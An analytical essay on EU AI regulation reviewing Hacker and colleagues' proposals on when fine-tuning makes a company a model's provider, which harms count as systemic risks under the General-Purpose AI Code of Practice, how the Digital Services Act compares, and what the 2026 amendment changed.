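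The proposal has two weak points. The authors keep the existing exception for providers that prohibit high-risk uses, so a developer could avoid the duty by adding a line to its terms of use. Some of the information may also not exist. An interviewee from Jungheinrich, a maker of forklift trucks, called it "a chicken-and-egg problem" that the provider does not know what the customer will use the model for. A duty to share documents does not solve that, although testing access would help.

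### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Companies often fine-tune an existing model instead of training their own. Article 25 of the Act determines when someone who changes a high-risk system becomes its provider, but it has no such rule for models. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose an "Article 25 for GPAI" (general-purpose AI), drawing on the 2025 paper by Hacker and Holweg. A company would become a model's provider if it put its own name or trademark on the model or substantially modified it.

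They would define "substantially" using the test in the Commission's guidelines, under which a modification generally counts as substantial if it uses at least one third of the computation that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 10^22 FLOP uses a thousandth of that, so under this test the company would remain only a user of the model.

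The line rises with the amount of computation used to train the original model. A run of 10^24 FLOP is well below the line for the model in this example, but above it for a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, where the line is about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Many developers do not publish their training computation. If a company cannot find or estimate it, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

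The test is clear and spares nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, but computation is a poor measure of danger, because a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Hacker and colleagues address this problem in the full study, though not in the white paper. They suggest that companies could be required to carry out "consequence scanning" for changes below the one-third threshold, checking whether the change makes the model materially riskier, for example through biased data. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that the new article was meant to remove. The study does not specify what happens if the check finds a higher risk, including whether the company would then become the provider.

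In the systemic-risk paper, Hacker and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg among those who doubt that training computation is still a reliable way to classify models. The same doubt applies to a one-third rule. If lawmakers adopted such a rule, they could let the Commission adjust the figure by delegated act, as the Act already does for the 10^25 threshold.

Hacker and colleagues also ask who should pay when a modified model causes harm. They would give the company that modified it a right to run chosen inputs through the original model. If a bank's fine-tuned model rejects applicants unfairly and the original does the same, the bank can argue that the fault was there before it modified the model. Hacker and colleagues would state this right in a new recital. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind on their own, so a right that companies are meant to enforce would be safer in the article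 itself.

They also propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit the original versions of their models. If a developer did not deposit its model and a modified version caused harm, courts would presume that the original was defective and its developer at fault. The developer could rebut this with verified documents or a confidential demonstration to a neutral third party. The presumption would put the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, but it would also make depositing a model much less voluntary.

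Neither Article 25 proposal appears among the reported changes in the 2026 amendment. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions only the postponed high-risk rules. A brief news report could easily leave out a small change to Article 25(2), so this is weak evidence that the duty to cooperate was not amended. The evidence is slightly stronger for the modification rule, since the amendment left the core rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

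## Which harms count as systemic risks under the Code

A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter promises to assess and reduce systemic risks, so how much it must do depends on which harms count as systemic risks. In their paper on systemic risk, Hacker and colleagues argue that the Code neglects harms such as discrimination, false information and environmental damage, and that the AI Act defines systemic risk too narrowly.

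According to a footnote in the 2025 preprint by Hacker and colleagues, Hacker and Kasirzadeh were joint lead authors, and Edwards contributed work on the Act and the Code. The criticism of the Code may therefore be as much Edwards's work as Hacker's.

### What signatories have to assess

Under Measure 2.1 of the chapter, signatories must always treat four risks as systemic. The European Commission's text calls them "specified systemic risks" and lists them in Appendix 1.4:

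- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For other harms, signatories first list candidates from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to draw on the appendix's examples, which include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and false content. They then study the nature and sources of each candidate and decide whether it is systemic.

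Hacker and colleagues see a "fundamental rights gap" in the Code. Appendix 1.1 names fundamental rights, but Appendix 1.4 mentions them only in passing, under manipulation. They doubt that providers and the AI Office will give much attention to harms outside the four risks listed in Appendix 1.4. In the preprint, they say, without citing a source, that large American technology companies and the "existential risk lobby" both wanted this focus. The published version omits that claim.

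Signatories must consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk, but they may conclude that it is not, which they cannot do for cyberattacks. A company that reaches that conclusion has followed the Code and does not have to take any of the later steps for discrimination.

The authors read too much into the Code on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They say Appendix 1.3.2 recognises hallucinations as a potential systemic risk, but it lists a tendency to hallucinate as a possible source of risk, not as a risk itself. The mention of false content in Appendix 1.1 would have supported their point better.

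### The three tests in Article 3(65)

To decide whether a candidate counts, signatories apply three tests from Article 3(65) of the Act, which the Code repeats as "essential characteristics". A systemic risk must:

- be specific to high-impact capabilities, those at least on a par with the most advanced models;
- have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
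- be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Hacker and colleagues infer that high-impact capabilities alone do not put a model in the second tier, because it must also pose a risk that meets this definition. They give the example of a very advanced model with near-perfect guardrails, which would fall outside the tier. The preprint argued, more convincingly, that safeguards should not count at this stage because they are what Article 55 requires. Otherwise a provider could avoid the duties because of safeguards it would then be free to remove.

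The word "specific" is the hardest to interpret, and the authors consider three readings. Under the strictest, a type of risk must occur only in the most advanced models. Hardly any would then qualify, perhaps not even those in Appendix 1.4, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.

On another reading, a risk would be specific if it were significantly higher in the most advanced models. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose an older model gives an attacker a one in 100,000 chance of building a biological weapon, and a newer model gives one in 1,000. If the harm is equally severe, the newer model's risk is 100 times higher, so it would be specific. If both models gave a one in 1,000 chance, the risk would not be specific, however severe the harm.

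Under the broadest reading, a capability counts as high-impact if the most advanced models have it, even if older ones do too. Writing text would then be a high-impact capability, and hallucinations and large-scale discrimination could easily qualify as systemic risks.

The authors would prefer an open definition but accept that comparing risk levels is the better reading of the current law. Recital 110 describes systemic risks that increase with capabilities. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that these capabilities set the most advanced models apart.

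Those arguments are convincing, but the authors' appeal to the Code's list of capabilities is weaker. They call the list in Appendix 1.3.1 narrow and cite cyberattack skills as an example. But the list also includes using tools and processing several kinds of media, which are common capabilities, and it covers possible sources of risk without defining high-impact capabilities. Recital (i) of the chapter gives their position better support, because under it signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by considering the probability and severity of harm. Neither the Code nor the paper specifies how large the difference between models must be.

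### The objections to "most advanced" and "Union market"

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones makes its legal status depend on its competitors. In the preprint's example, GPT-4o could drop out of the second tier within months because better models had appeared, even though its users and potential for harm had not changed. It might become more dangerous if its developer neglected it in favour of newer models.

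The preprint therefore suggests a fixed point of comparison, such as the best models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force. The Commission's guidelines reject a fixed level, and the published paper leaves the suggestion out. The presumption based on training computation limits the problem because it still applies when a competitor releases a better model. But the provider of an ageing model could use the comparison to contest its classification. In a statement on the page *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the EU market, but OpenAI has since released far more capable models.

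Hacker and colleagues also object that less advanced models can do serious harm. Their best example is "nudification", the use of ordinary image models to make fake nude pictures of real people. Their second example, recurring failures from "legacy AI in banking", is doubtful because the study they cite, judging by its title, is about using generative AI to find the causes of failures in old banking systems.

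They object to the market test because damage to equality or democracy may barely show up in economic figures. As long as the test remains, they would read "Union market" broadly, as a market that the law creates and that includes fundamental rights. This reading is strained, because any serious violation of rights would then affect the market and the test would exclude almost nothing. Their better argument for abolishing the test is that the Digital Services Act has no such test, even though it rests on the same treaty provision on the internal market.

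### Discrimination, hallucinations and environmental harm

The authors acknowledge that the evidence on whether advanced models discriminate more is mixed. They cite Anthropic research in which larger models, with suitable training, showed less of some explicit biases. A study of more than 50 language models found that implicit bias, which appears in associations rather than open statements, tended to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. Another study found that larger models were not reliably fairer.

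Hacker's analysis still concludes that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. It also identifies a market impact, since biased hiring tools keep qualified people out of jobs and biased credit scores restrict access to capital.

However, wider use does not make the risk specific to advanced capabilities. Suppose an old and a new model each treat one job applicant in 50 unfairly, but employers use the old one for 100,000 applications and the new one for 10 million. The new model is no more biased, but it produces 200,000 unfair decisions instead of 2,000 because of its reach, which Article 3(65) mentions separately. The authors could reply that employers choose the new model for its capabilities. But then almost any harm from a popular model would be specific, which comes close to the open reading they reject.

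They are stricter about hallucinations. They accept that rates fall as models improve, so the risk does not seem specific to the most advanced models. They still see "a narrow road" to treating hallucinations as a systemic risk, because advanced models may present false claims more persuasively, with sources that look genuine, so more people act on them. The preprint had excluded hallucinations from the systemic-risk rules altogether.

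The two results are hard to reconcile, because wider use and greater trust apply to hallucinations too. If a new model made half as many false statements per answer but gave ten times as many answers, it would produce five times as many false statements. If this kind of increase makes one harm specific, it makes the other specific too.

The hallucination rates in the paper come from tests done in 2024 or earlier. They include 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4 in a study on systematic reviews, and 17% and 33% for legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now uses a different measure, which is how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In two reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026),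 the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%.

These figures are not comparable with the older ones, and a high rate need not mean many false answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest gives six false answers, as does one that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest. But in these figures, leading models of the same period differ widely in how readily they guess, so general progress alone does not determine the rate, and the paper's account of steady decline is too simple. This variation does not strengthen the case that hallucinations meet the test, because a problem that varies so much among advanced models is hard to call specific to advanced capabilities.

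Hacker's analysis classifies environmental harm as systemic because advanced models, especially reasoning models, use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. It cites the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on the market impact.

Three steps in this argument need more support. Article 3(65) refers to a model's capabilities, not the energy used to produce them, and a more efficient model can have the same capabilities while using less energy. The two institutions' reports concern climate risk in general, not the share that comes from AI. The authors also do not explain how the harm spreads along the value chain, although they could argue that every product built on a model adds to its energy use. Their conclusion is possible but much less certain than they suggest.

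### How the Digital Services Act differs

Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act deals with systemic risk better. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and well-being. The law does not compare services with the most advanced ones.

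The Code explicitly names non-discrimination. False claims about a candidate or a private person can count as risks to elections or fundamental rights. The Code does not list the environment, but the authors agree with scholars who include environmental harm as a risk to health and fundamental rights.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to a model only through a service that the Act covers. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a step the authors had supported. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU and that the new duties start in January 2027.

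It is less clear whether these duties cover ordinary conversation, in which the model may answer without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the designation to cover only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. On that reading, the law would cover a false claim about a candidate made during a web search, but not the same claim made without one. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The legal scholar Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, finds the classification defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it.

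### The proposed reforms and the case for a short list

The authors take their alternative concept of systemic risk from finance, where the 2008 crisis showed how one failure can set off others. They consider the scale of a harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is reversible and whether it can cascade through connected systems. The concept covers cases that the Act's focus on single advanced models can miss, such as several ordinary models that share a flaw and fail together. But it has no thresholds, and all three harms they test qualify.

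Hacker's analysis proposes amending the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models carry duties. The definition would no longer refer to the most advanced models or the Union market. Lawmakers could still limit the duties by training computation, benchmark results, release date or company size, to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement. This would be clearer than the present text, because a threshold would no longer imply that models below it are harmless.

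They also want companies to assess AI and platform risks together. Their example is Grok, the AI model on the platform X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent. Assessing Grok alone would miss how quickly X can spread such images, and assessing X alone could miss how easily Grok makes them.

The preprint suggests adding large-scale discrimination and systematic misinformation to the Code's four specified risks, or having the Code explain when signatories should presume that a risk to fundamental rights is systemic. The paper's published version repeats neither suggestion.

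There are good reasons to keep the list short. For every risk they identify, signatories must write scenarios, gather information, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release. A fifth specified risk would add this work for every model in the second tier. A short list also makes the AI Office's expectations clearer to companies than open categories like those in the Digital Services Act would. The paper itself cites critics who say the Act's categories invite political pressure and negotiation with platforms, and that experts from different fields can reach incompatible findings.

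Some harms are also hard to measure in the model itself. Testers can check before release how much a model helps with a cyberattack, but whether it discriminates depends more on how a customer uses it. The provider may not know whether that use is sorting job applications or drafting emails. The Act's high-risk rules address hiring tools directly, and according to the preprint, the Commission is likely to rely on them at first. But those rules will not apply to employment until December 2027.

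A wider list of risks may not require a new method for each one. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, including specialists in discrimination and bias, on 27 possible measures. The experts considered many of the measures effective and feasible against various systemic risks, above all incident reporting and, before release, risk assessments and outside audits. The survey collected opinions and did not test the measures.

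The preprint's proposed presumption for some fundamental-rights risks seems better than a longer list. A company would have to give reasons for dismissing discrimination as a risk, but would not need a full assessment if its model raised no such concern.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 3(65) unchanged. In Article 3, it changes only the definition of a safety component and adds definitions of smaller companies. It bans AI systems that are meant for nudification, or that make it easy and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies however advanced the model is. This supports the authors' point that less advanced models can do serious harm, but it shows that the EU can act against such harm without calling it systemic.

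The amendment also concerns the Code's legal effect and the duty to cooperate with other companies. Under Recital 41, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", contrary to the paper's claim, and the Commission can no longer give a code general validity. Article 25(2) now specifies the information and access that a system's original provider must give, much as Hacker, Kilian and Costas proposed, but it still does not bind model providers.

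The Digital Services Act keeps some priority over the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act already presumes that the largest platforms and search engines meet the corresponding AI Act duties for models they embed, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues read the Commission's proposal as going further by leaving advance investigations entirely to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. Recital 32, as adopted, makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for AI systems in these services. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the Digital Services Act team may ask for its opinion.

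The authors want a joint assessment, but this is not one. Under the same recital, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Digital Services Act also has no obvious category for loss of control, so its risk assessment could hardly replace the Code's for that risk.
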